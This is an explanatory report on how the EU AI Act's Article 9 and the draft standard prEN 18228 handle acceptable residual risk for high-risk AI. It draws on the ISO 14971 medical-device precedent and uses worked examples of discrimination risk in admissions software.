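# Can EU AI Act harmonised standards define "acceptable" residual risk for high-risk AI?

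## What the AI Act requires and what the Commission asked of the standard

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, lists examples of these systems, including CV-sorting software for recruitment, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, exam scoring, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

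Article 9 of the Act applies to the provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. The provider must identify the risks the system poses, reduce them, and then consider the risk that remains, called the residual risk. Article 9 permits residual risk only if it "is judged to be acceptable", but the Act sets no limit on how much is acceptable.

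Many providers will look to a harmonised standard to learn what residual risk is acceptable. This is a European standard written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies for general and for electrotechnical matters, are writing one for Article 9. Under their 2026 draft, prEN 18228, providers set their own risk acceptability criteria, the rules, fixed in advance, for deciding whether to accept a residual risk. Could a standard set the limit instead, and should it? The answer matters most to people who take no part in the judgement. A loan applicant, for example, bears the risk of a wrong score, while the company that sells the scoring software decides whether that risk is small enough.

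### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 describes a process that the provider plans, runs and keeps updating over the system's whole life. It has four steps:

1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. Fundamental rights are those in the EU Charter, such as non-discrimination, privacy and education.
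2. The provider estimates and evaluates the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Once the system is on the market, monitoring data feed into this step too.
3. The provider adopts measures against the risks. Article 9(5) puts design and development first: they must eliminate or reduce each risk as far as technically feasible. For risks that survive this, the provider adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate. Information for deployers, the organisations that use the system, comes last, with training if they need it.
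4. The provider judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system overall.

Suppose a provider of CV-sorting software finds in its tests that the system ranks women below men with the same qualifications. Under Article 9(5), the provider must first try to fix the design, perhaps by using different training data or changing the inputs that produce the gap. If a gap persists, the provider can add a control, such as human review of every rejection. It can also warn employers in the instructions and train their recruiters. A small gap may still remain, and the provider then has to decide whether it is acceptable, both by itself and together with the system's other remaining risks.

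The phrase "is judged" does not specify who judges. The duty falls on the provider, so the provider judges first, and a supervisory authority may later disagree. The text also does not specify whose tolerance of risk counts: the provider's, the employer's, the rejected applicant's or society's.

The Act also leaves open how to measure risk. Article 3 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not say how to weigh one against the other. A provider cannot tell from the Act whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of serious injury is better or worse than a one-in-fifty chance of a wrongly refused loan, yet judging "overall" residual risk can require such comparisons. Article 9 also does not mention benefits, so it is unclear whether a diagnostic tool that helps many patients may carry more risk than one that helps few.

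Article 9(8) comes closest to setting a numerical limit on risk. It requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose, so a provider must decide what counts as a pass before running the tests, but the provider still chooses the thresholds. Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information, and Article 9(9) requires the provider to consider people under 18 and other vulnerable groups, but neither provision sets how much risk may remain.

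### How a standard gains legal effect

Nobody has to follow a harmonised standard. Providers want to because of a legal effect that the standard gains at the end of a long route. The European Commission described that route in its reply to an inquiry from the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions:

1. The Commission issues a standardisation request, which the standards bodies may accept or refuse.
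2. JTC 21, the joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standard. Commission officials attend as observers, without a vote and without a hand in the drafting.
3. The draft goes to public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment through the members of CEN and CENELEC.
4. Those members hold a formal vote, and ratification follows.
5. The Commission assesses the result against the Act and against its own request.
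6. If satisfied, the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU. This is citation.

Once the standard is cited, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning the law assumes that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who would have to disprove conformity. Member states and the European Parliament can still object formally after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

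The presumption of conformity applies only to the extent that the standard covers the Act's requirements. Each standard has an Annex Z that maps its clauses to those requirements, and the drafters must disclose there any that the standard covers only in part. Suppose the Commission cites a standard that lets providers write their own criteria for acceptable residual risk, and its Annex Z claims full coverage of Article 9(5). A provider with lenient criteria could then claim the presumption by following every clause. An authority that thought the residual risk too high would have to prove it, without a limit in the Act or the standard to rely on. How serious this problem is depends on how tightly the standard constrains the criteria.

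Under Annex IV of the Act, a provider who uses no cited standard must include in its technical documentation a detailed description of the solutions it adopted instead. A national authority can also demand proof of conformity. For Article 9, this means the provider must argue in writing that the residual risk is acceptable, again without an official benchmark. Most providers of systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, assess their own conformity. But a provider of a biometric system who has not fully applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's own technical rules where those exist, must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated.

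### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission first requested AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final. Its current request is the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), or C(2025)3871. It lists ten subjects, starting with risk management.

The two-paragraph risk-management entry in the request's annex requires the standard to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 9. The standard must also use the Act's definition of risk, which combines probability and severity, and treat risk management as a continuous, iterative process across the lifecycle. The Commission did not set an acceptable level of risk or ask CEN and CENELEC to set one, though it did not forbid them to. But the judgement on residual risk is one of the elements of Article 9, so a standard that omitted it would not satisfy the request.

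The general part of the annex places more emphasis on compliance that an outsider can check. Where applicable, the standards must include "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. They must also serve the aim that high-risk systems pose no "unacceptable risks" to important public interests. But the Commission allowed specifications to be process-based or methodology-based, so it did not rule out a standard that prescribes how to reach a judgement and leaves the result to the provider.

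In the entry on accuracy, the Commission asked for specifications that ensure an "appropriate level" of accuracy and, where justified, for metrics to measure it against "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system. The risk-management entry contains no comparable request. The Commission did, however, leave CEN and CENELEC free to write specifications for particular sectors. Any limit on residual risk would seem to fit best in those, because an error rate that is tolerable in exam scoring may not be tolerable in surgery.

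The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, had taken a similar position in 2024. In its brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the JRC accepted that the standards need not prescribe specific risk treatment measures for every AI system. But it said they should contain clear and explicit requirements on processes and outcomes, and key criteria that providers must observe, for example when testing their mitigation measures.

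The word "outcomes" matters because a standard could require a flawless procedure and still permit a bad result. However, the JRC did not specify the outcome in terms of acceptable risk. Its advice on accuracy suggests one approach. The JRC wrote that standards may be unable to prescribe thresholds for every system, so they should mainly ensure that the chosen thresholds are demonstrably appropriate and effective. Applied to residual risk, this would let the provider choose the limit but require the provider to justify it.

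### How the Commission will assess the result

The Commission plans to use a checklist for its final assessment that it originally agreed with CEN and CENELEC for the outside consultants who review standards. According to the Commission's summary for the Ombudsman, a standard should be clear enough to "leave no room for arbitrary choices" and should avoid interpreting legal requirements. Its tests should be reproducible and demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

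These criteria create a conflict for a risk-management standard. Letting every provider choose its own acceptability criteria appears to leave room for arbitrary choice, unless the standard constrains that choice so closely that two competent providers with the same system would choose similar criteria. A fixed limit invites the opposite objection, because anyone who defines "acceptable" is interpreting Article 9. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman does not resolve the conflict.

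The Commission has applied the checklist once, in February 2025, when about a dozen officials from its digital department and the JRC reviewed all the draft AI standards. The main problems they found were with the granularity of the technical requirements, how the standards work together, and their structure and scope. They did not list acceptability as a main problem, although the complaint about granularity could well include it.

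The Commission has been firmer on the meaning of "risk". It examined ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as a possible basis for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to run a quality management system. It found the standard unsuitable because of "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective. The JRC brief explains that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals.

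That decision concerned Article 17, but the reasoning applies at least as strongly to Article 9. A bank might find a certain rate of scoring errors acceptable because the errors cost it little. Acceptability criteria set on that basis would reflect the bank's losses when they should reflect the harm to the people being scored. So although the Commission has not set a limit on acceptable risk, it has in effect ruled out basing one on the losses of an organisation such as the bank.

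### Common specifications and the timetable

Article 41 lets the Commission adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules and carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards. It may do so if, for instance, the standards bodies miss their deadline or the standards do not adequately address fundamental rights, but only where no suitable standard has been cited and none is expected within a reasonable time. In principle, the Commission could therefore write acceptability criteria itself.

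The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications "at this stage". It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards failed its assessment. The guidance published since then, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), of 19 May, only helps providers work out whether a system is high-risk. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that guidance on the compliance obligations is to follow. A search found no later Commission statement on acceptability itself.

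The standards are well behind schedule. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with updates to October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the extended one of August 2025. The delay was one reason for the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. Providers of Annex III systems now have to comply from 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

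One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed the process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal of 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. EN 18286 supports Article 17, which requires a provider's quality management system to include the risk management system of Article 9. The Commission requested a separate standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, which was still in development in October, as were the other requested standards. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027.

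The amendment could also avoid parts of the problem for Annex I products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where other EU product laws already give equal or better protection, and in those cases it may limit the application of individual requirements, including Article 9. By 1 August 2027 it is also due to publish guidelines that cover Article 9(10), which lets providers include AI risks in a risk management process that another EU law already requires. Medical device makers have such a process and long experience deciding which residual risks to accept.

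## The medical-device precedent: ISO 14971

ISO 14971 is the international risk-management standard for medical devices, including software. It requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for accepting risks but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its scope clause, as reproduced by the Slovenian standards body SIST (2020). ISO first published the standard in 2000 and confirmed the current edition (ISO, 2019) in March 2025. CEN has adopted that edition in Europe as EN ISO 14971.

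According to its introduction, the standard leaves the levels open because patients, doctors, hospitals, governments and the public can each value the same risk differently. Their views depend partly on whether exposure seems involuntary and whether it affects a vulnerable group. The manufacturer is only one of the stakeholders, yet under the standard it judges which residual risks are acceptable.

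### From policy to judgement

Jos van Vroonhoven, in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, describes the process as convener of the working group responsible for the standard. For the question of acceptability, it comes down to six steps:

1. Top management sets a policy for establishing acceptability criteria. The policy must reflect the law wherever the company will sell the device, relevant international standards, the state of the art and the known concerns of stakeholders.
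2. The manufacturer derives criteria for the particular device from this policy and writes them into its risk management plan.
3. It identifies hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to a hazard. For each one it estimates the severity of the possible harm and its probability.
4. If a risk fails the criteria, the manufacturer must control it, preferably through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and lastly through warnings and training.
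5. It judges each residual risk against the criteria. If a risk still fails and further control is not practicable, the manufacturer may examine whether the benefits of using the device outweigh that risk. If they do not, it must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.
6. It weighs the overall residual risk, with every remaining risk taken together, against the benefits of the device. The criteria for this step can differ from those for single risks.

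Van Vroonhoven links the objectivity of the criteria to when they are set. A company that has written down its criteria at the planning stage cannot quietly change them once it sees the results. But these steps do not make different companies set the same criteria. Many use a risk chart, a grid of probability against severity with zones for negligible and unacceptable risk, and each company can define the chart's levels for itself. Van Vroonhoven warns that a chart alone is not enough, because the criteria must also take account of regulations and standards.

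### Two manufacturers, one risk

An invented example shows how far the results can differ. A hospital uses a program that calculates drug doses. In 1 of every 1,000 uses the program creates a hazardous situation by proposing too high a dose. Staff catch most of these errors, but 1 in 100 causes serious harm. ISO 14971 users often call the first probability P1 and the second P2, and multiply them:

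P = P1 × P2 = 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Over a million uses, the program would seriously harm about 10 patients. Manufacturer A accepts that risk because its ceiling for serious harm is 1 in 10,000, or 100 patients per million uses. Manufacturer B does not, because its ceiling is 1 in 1,000,000. Both companies can have followed the ISO 14971 process correctly.

B may still be able to sell the program if it adds controls or, where no further control is practicable, shows that the benefits outweigh the risk. A need not do either for this risk because its limit for acceptable risk is higher, but it must still weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits.

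### The European dispute

The European Commission opposed this kind of freedom. In November 2010, it formally objected to several harmonised standards, including the European version of ISO 14971. A month earlier, a regular review had confirmed the 2007 edition of ISO 14971 by a broad majority.

The result was CEN's *EN ISO 14971:2012*. CEN left the standard's requirements unchanged but rewrote the Z annexes that map it to EU law. The new annexes listed seven "content deviations" from the EU's medical device directives.

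One deviation was that ISO 14971 seemed to let manufacturers choose the threshold for acceptable risk and weigh only the risks above it against the benefits. The main device directive, 93/42/EEC, required them to reduce all risks as far as possible and weigh all of them against the benefits. CEN's annex therefore barred manufacturers from applying any acceptability criteria before they had met those two duties. Manufacturer A could not stop reducing the risk just because it was below the company's own ceiling.

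Another deviation concerned whether companies may consider cost when reducing risk. An annex to the 2007 edition described reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows a company to stop when further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The directive required reduction "as far as possible", which CEN read as ruling out economic considerations.

The other deviations further limited manufacturers' choices. For example, manufacturers could not ignore negligible risks, and they had to do a benefit-risk analysis even if every risk met their own criteria. They also had to apply every type of control that improved safety, even if the first had already brought the risk below their threshold.

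Notified bodies and industry associations replied in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). They argued that "as far as possible", read strictly, gives manufacturers no point at which to stop reducing risk and could make devices too expensive for many patients. They also cited a recital of the directive that called for taking account of "technical and economical considerations" compatible with a high level of protection.

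The group proposed several points at which a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. It preferred the point at which the manufacturer had applied the control measures in a harmonised standard for that type of device. Without such a standard, the manufacturer could use other recognised standards, or historical data and best medical practice. The manufacturer could also stop when further measures would not improve safety.

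The Commission did not accept the paper. The recital does support the view that the directive allowed some consideration of cost, but it does not specify how much cost is too much. Similarly, the group's own test treated a risk as acceptable if death or a serious deterioration of health was "unlikely", without giving a probability.

### The law sets limits on the criteria

The Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), settled part of the dispute. Its Annex I defines reducing risks "as far as possible" as reducing them without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio, and the definition does not mention cost.

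Suppose a confirmation screen in the dosing program would cut hazardous situations from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 5,000, lowering the risk of serious harm to 1 in 500,000. Manufacturer A would have to add the screen, even though it already meets its own ceiling. It could leave the screen out if the delay the screen caused in emergencies would harm more patients than the screen protected.

The Regulation also requires the remaining risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. Section 4 of its Annex I requires manufacturers to manage risks so that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged acceptable". Article 9(5) of the AI Act uses almost the same words.

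The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 moved closer to EU law. It defines "benefit" and requires every manufacturer to evaluate overall residual risk in relation to the benefits, but it still sets no acceptable levels of risk. The standards body BSI notes in *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* that the new edition also dropped the old Annex D, the source of many of the 2012 deviations. Van Vroonhoven, who sat on the working group for the 2014 consensus paper, concluded that no deviations from the Regulation's risk management requirements remained.

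CEN's *EN ISO 14971:2019/A11:2021* (2021) then added new Z annexes without changing the technical content. Annex ZA sets a condition for using the standard under the Medical Device Regulation: the manufacturer's policy "shall ensure that the criteria comply" with the Regulation's general safety and performance requirements, which include the duties to reduce risks as far as possible and to weigh them against benefits. Under the amendment, manufacturers have to build these legal duties into their criteria, whereas in 2012 they had to meet the duties before applying their criteria.

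The consolidated version of *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1182* (2021) shows that the Commission cited the amended standard in May 2022. But the resulting presumption of conformity is narrow. For the duty to bring residual risk to an acceptable level, Annex ZA covers only the process and states that "Device-specific execution of the process is not covered." The table of covered requirements also omits the general duty to make devices safe, with risks that are acceptable when weighed against the benefits.

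Manufacturer A can therefore claim the presumption for its process if its policy meets the condition, but not for its judgement that a 1 in 10,000 risk of serious harm is acceptable or that its dosing program is safe enough. This largely prevents a lenient company from using a cited standard to shield its own threshold from challenge.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

The Commission can cite a standard that does not specify acceptable risk levels, as it did with ISO 14971. The draft AI standard, prEN 18228, has a scope sentence almost identical to the one in ISO 14971. However, the Commission cited ISO 14971 under a law that specifies when manufacturers should stop reducing risk and what they should weigh it against.

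The AI Act gives providers less direction. Article 9 requires them to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, but it has no rule on weighing the remaining risk against benefits. If the AI standard only required a provider's criteria to comply with Article 9, the provider would still have to work out what "judged to be acceptable" means.

Copying the narrow coverage of Annex ZA might also fall short of the Commission's request for an AI standard that comprehensively covers Article 9. However, an annex that excluded the result for each system would protect the public from lenient criteria.

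Medical-device manufacturers also have more evidence for judging whether a residual risk is acceptable. The Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical evaluation and follow-up after a device goes on sale, and manufacturers can use experience with similar devices to estimate probabilities. They also have standards for particular hazards, such as EN 556-1, which is on the European Commission's list of cited standards and covers when a device may be labelled "sterile". Its traditional threshold is at most a one-in-a-million chance that a living microorganism remains on the device. A standard can therefore set a numerical limit, at least where the hazard is narrow and experts agree on how to measure it.

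Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring systems must test them and monitor them in use, but they have nothing comparable to the clinical evidence for medical devices. ISO 14971 also defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A manufacturer can rank injuries from brief discomfort to death, but the standard has no such scale for discrimination or loss of privacy.

Outside review is also stronger for medical devices. All but the lowest-risk devices generally need a notified body's involvement before sale. According to the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group, that body's role includes assessing whether the clinical benefits outweigh the risks to patients and users. Under the AI Act, most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so a poor choice of criteria may go unnoticed until an authority investigates or someone is harmed.

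AI in medical devices can rely on the same evidence and outside review as other devices. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026) reports that the May 2026 deal to amend the AI Act kept medical technologies under both the AI Act and the device regulations. This may change under a Commission proposal of December 2025, which would make the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). In a September press release, *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), the TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing and inspection bodies, warned against removing medical devices from the AI Act.

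The greatest difference is who benefits. A patient put at risk by the dosing program usually also stands to gain from treatment. The manufacturer must disclose significant residual risks, so a doctor can choose another device if the risk is too high for that patient. With CV-sorting software, the employer saves time while a wrongly rejected applicant loses a job opportunity. The applicant usually has no say in which software the employer uses. Better software may help applicants as a group, but that does little for the person it wrongly rejects.

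The Medical Device Regulation has a separate rule for certain products without a medical purpose, such as some brain stimulators. Because there is no medical benefit to weigh, these products must present no risk, or no more than the "maximum acceptable risk" consistent with a high level of protection. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/2346* (2022) sets common specifications for them, including rules on risk management. These products may be a closer parallel to credit scoring than the dosing program is, since the person at risk may get no benefit to justify it. But the Medical Device Regulation gives no figure for the maximum, and CEN's annex again relies on the manufacturer to set criteria that comply with the law.

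## The draft AI risk-management standard and fundamental rights

prEN 18228 follows the approach of ISO 14971 but applies it to a kind of harm that ISO 14971 leaves out. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft that went to public enquiry in May, requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The process covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. A company that sells exam-scoring software would therefore have to decide in advance how much risk of discrimination it will accept.

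### How the scope changed

The project began in March 2024 with a different scope, which appears on *AI Risk Management*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Under that scope, the standard would provide methods for determining whether a provider's measures would lead to "an acceptable level of risk", and it was addressed to people affected by AI as well as to organisations that provide or use it. JTC 21 finalised the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. The scope in the May draft addresses only providers.

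The earlier scope did not commit the standard to a numerical level of acceptable risk either. But determining whether measures achieve an acceptable level requires some idea of what that level is, so the standard might have supplied at least a test for it. The new scope does not commit the standard to providing such a test.

### Acceptability in the clauses

The free preview in iTeh's *AI Risk Management*, a page of an online standards shop, includes the table of contents and most of the definitions. The clause titles show when a provider makes each decision about acceptability:

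1. Management sets a policy for establishing the risk acceptability criteria (clause 4.2.2).
2. The provider establishes criteria for residual risk, which it must also keep up to date, and separate criteria for the overall residual risk (4.4).
3. It evaluates the risks it has identified and estimated (7).
4. After applying controls, it evaluates each residual risk (9.3).
5. It evaluates the overall residual risk (10).

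Clause 4.4, which is about four pages long, matters most because its requirements largely determine how much freedom providers have. The titles of its two main parts both refer to a "process" for establishing criteria, which is consistent with a standard that leaves the levels of acceptable risk open.

Two annexes add guidance. Annex C.3 covers setting acceptability criteria for interferences with fundamental rights. The contents list in DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, shows that C.3 includes a part on assessing "the extent of an interference". Earlier parts of Annex C cover who has a legal duty to respect a right, and the right's scope, strength and character. Annex D, on objective evidence for the criteria, takes up at most one of the draft's 71 pages. Both annexes are "informative", so a provider can conform to the standard without following them. Any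 binding rule on criteria for rights would have to be in the main clauses.

The draft standard defines acceptable risk as risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society", so a provider should not simply apply its own tolerance. A note adds that consultation, including with affected people, helps bring different views into the criteria.

An earlier version of prEN 18228 included a note on how providers can verify their handling of risks to rights. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft of the quality management standard EN 18286, reproduces it. The note only lists measures that verification "can include": consulting affected people or their representatives, testing in real-world conditions, review by independent experts, and consulting the public bodies that enforce these rights. In the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, the note no longer appears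 under the definition of verification, though JTC 21 may have moved it to a later clause.

### Where the draft stands

A 12-week enquiry ballot on prEN 18228 began on 7 May 2026, according to ISS (2026), the Serbian standards body. It would have ended around 30 July. In Germany, however, DIN published a new edition in German and English on 11 September and took comments until 11 November. A search found no published result of the ballot.

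If the enquiry result is positive, the standard may be published without a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced this temporary shortcut for AI standards, and said JTC 21 would then deal with enquiry comments in the next version. Objections to the acceptability clauses could therefore go unaddressed until after the first version is published.

A negative result would mean another round of revision, which might not take long. ETUC reported that the draft of EN 18286 drew 1,288 comments and failed its enquiry vote, which closed at the end of January 2026. CEN and CENELEC still adopted the finished standard in July. iTeh lists prEN 18228 for publication on 30 March 2027, a month after the Commission's request expires.

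### Why rights are harder than injuries

Anita Prinzie raised this problem in *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, on a forum run by StandICT.eu, an EU-funded project on technology standards. Prinzie wrote that many methods exist for defining acceptable risks to health and safety, but methods are lacking for fundamental rights. Prinzie gave the example of an AI system that decides who can enrol in an education programme. Wrongly rejecting a student might infringe the right to education, and the system's benefits typically cannot compensate for that. The only reply recommended combining technical, legal and ethical perspectives and involving affected people, but offered no method for setting the acceptable level of risk.

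Newer guidance helps organisations assess risks to rights. ETUC describes a December 2025 guide that the Danish Institute for Human Rights published with a partner organisation. Under it, organisations discuss the severity and likelihood of harm with affected people before they deploy a system. This helps them reach a judgement, but they still have to make it themselves. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a set of compliance questions for recruitment software, similarly asks providers how they define "acceptable residual risk" and why they consider each remaining risk acceptable.

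Part of the difficulty is that prEN 18228 defines harm to include any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no detriment. Reading someone's personal data without their consent, for example, interferes with their privacy even if nothing else happens.

Probability is less useful for assessing risks to fundamental rights than risks of physical injury. A program that calculates drug doses may injure a patient, so it makes sense to ask how often it does. But software that films students at home to catch cheating interferes with their privacy every time it runs, so the question is whether the interference is justified.

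Severity is also hard to measure, because a loss of privacy and a lost university place have no common unit. The draft allows for this by noting that its definition of severity "does not imply numerical measure".

The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. For an absolute right, a criterion that allowed one interference per million uses would permit something the law forbids, yet no provider can prove that the probability is zero. For a qualified right, a provider has to separate lawful interferences from unlawful ones. If it counts them together, it may treat a certain number of unlawful interferences as acceptable side effects.

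### An admissions example

An invented example shows what numerical criteria can and cannot do. A university wants to use software to sort applications. The provider tests it on 4,000 applicants whom experienced staff have judged to be qualified. Its criterion, fixed in advance, is that the software may wrongly reject no more than 2% of them. The software rejects 40, or 1%, so it passes. The provider then looks at disabled applicants separately:

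| Group | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled applicants | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Other applicants | 3,600 | 20 | 0.56% |
| All applicants | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |

Disabled applicants are nine times as likely as other applicants to be wrongly rejected. This difference is hard to see in the overall rate because only a tenth of applicants are disabled. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since with 20 rejections among 400 people, the true rate is probably between about 3% and 7%.

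A group-level criterion would reveal the problem, but the provider has to choose which criterion to use. If the 2% ceiling applies to each group separately, the software fails. If the provider then improves it so that it wrongly rejects only 8 of the 400 disabled applicants, their rate falls to exactly 2% and the software passes, although they are still 3.6 times as likely as the others to be wrongly rejected.

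The provider could also limit the ratio between the groups' rates, say to 2. But this limit only makes sense together with a ceiling, because the provider could meet it by wrongly rejecting more people. If the software wrongly rejected 90 of the 3,600 other applicants and the original results otherwise stayed the same, their rate would rise to 2.5%, half that of disabled applicants. The software would then pass, even though it would turn away 110 qualified people instead of 40.

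The rate also depends on how applicants are grouped. If 12 of the 20 disabled applicants in the table came from a group of 40 blind applicants, the rate for blind applicants would be 30%. The provider can discover this only if its test data show which applicants are blind.

A standard could require criteria for each relevant group without setting the figures itself. The definitions in prEN 18228 offer a starting point, since they link vulnerable groups to the characteristics protected by Article 21 of the EU Charter, which include disability. JTC 21 is also writing a separate standard, prEN 18283, which is to define measures for assessing bias.

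### What the Charter test adds

Software that passes every group criterion can still violate fundamental rights. In the example, the rights concerned are education and non-discrimination. Article 52 of the Charter allows limits on a right only if the law provides for them and they respect the essence of the right. Any limit must also be necessary and proportionate, and serve either a recognised public interest or the rights of others.

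The essence of a right is the part that no limit may take away. The software in the example wrongly rejects 5% of qualified disabled applicants. Rejecting everyone who completed the form with a screen reader would come much closer to violating the essence of the right, however low the overall error rate, because it would shut those people out entirely.

Necessity depends on the alternatives. Suppose university staff could review every low-scoring application from someone who had asked for extra exam time. The review would take two days a year and cut wrongful rejections of disabled applicants from 20 to 6. Without the review, the university could hardly claim that the 14 additional rejections were necessary. An error rate alone cannot show whether they were, because it contains no information about what else the university could have done.

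The Charter test also differs from the cost test in "as low as reasonably practicable" because it compares the limit on a person's right with the aim that limit serves. The company's costs may be relevant, but they are not decisive.

To assess proportionality, the university would have to weigh the six wrongful rejections that remain against its reason for using the software. More consistent decisions might be a stronger reason than a lower wage bill. The figures help, but they do not measure how much a university place is worth compared with consistency or lower wage costs.

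The cause of a gap matters too. If the software deducts points for absences caused by a disability, the university may be discriminating unlawfully, even if the rule affects only two people and has no visible effect on the group's error rate.

The test limits Prinzie's point about benefits. For a qualified right, benefits can count only if they serve a legitimate aim and the interference is necessary to achieve them. The university cannot offset 20 wrongful rejections with faster decisions for thousands of other applicants if it could have achieved that speed without the wrongful rejections.

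However, providers cannot simply apply Article 52 as another acceptability criterion. The Charter mainly binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Only some of its rights, including non-discrimination, can bind private parties directly, which is presumably why prEN 18228 defines "privately enforceable" rights. Article 52 also requires any limit on a right to be provided for by law, and a company's risk policy is not a law. A provider can use the Article 52 test to find weaknesses in its reasoning, but meeting its own criteria does not entitle it to limit anyone's rights.

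### Can risks to rights be graded?

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, argue that measuring risk is compatible with protecting fundamental rights. They start with the most familiar way of combining probability and severity, which is to multiply them for each possible event and add up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of event E and s(E) is its severity. Expected risk can make a very severe but unlikely harm look minor. With invented severity scores, a harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 1 in 100,000 has an expected risk of 0.01. A harm with a severity of 1 and a probability of 5% has an expected risk of 0.05, five times as much.

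The formula also needs a unit for severity. Money works for property damage but makes little sense for harm to freedom of expression. In its 2021 impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights.

Gasiola and colleagues therefore suggest ranking severity, for instance from low to very high, and assessing it before probability. They point out that courts already make such comparisons, for example when they decide that data protection outweighs the freedom to conduct a business in a particular case. Many such decisions could together produce a ranking. If a system affects the core of a right, the harm always outweighs the system's purpose, although a very low probability of harm may still justify a lower risk level.

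Their framework mainly explains how the Act sorts AI into prohibited, high-risk and minimal-risk systems, but it could also help providers set limits on residual risk. In the admissions example, a provider could rank wrongful exclusion from education as high severity and apply a stricter limit to it than to a delayed decision.

Article 9 requires a judgement on the overall residual risk, but ranks cannot be added up, so there is no way to total one "high" risk of discrimination and five "low" risks to privacy. A provider could avoid adding them by using a rule, such as rejecting any system with a residual risk above "medium". The provider would then have to explain why five low risks together never amount to a higher one.

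Gasiola and colleagues also warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose whichever method makes their risk look small. One way is to choose a convenient event. The chance that the admissions software wrongly rejects any one qualified applicant is 1%, but the chance that it wrongly rejects at least one of the 4,000 is practically 100%. Another way is to collect little data. If the provider tests only 20 disabled applicants and the true error rate is 5%, there is a 36% chance that it finds no errors at all:

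0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A provider could then report a rate of zero. A more cautious provider would report that the true rate could be as high as about 14%, because the test can rule out only higher rates with 95% confidence. The paper recommends requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. A standard could require these without setting an acceptable level of risk, and the estimates would make lenient criteria easier to spot.

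The objection to grading is that it can make value judgements look like technical ones. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) count choosing metrics, adding up different risks and setting acceptable levels among the decisions that need democratic legitimacy. Rights such as non-discrimination can be interpreted in several ways, and choosing a metric means choosing one interpretation.

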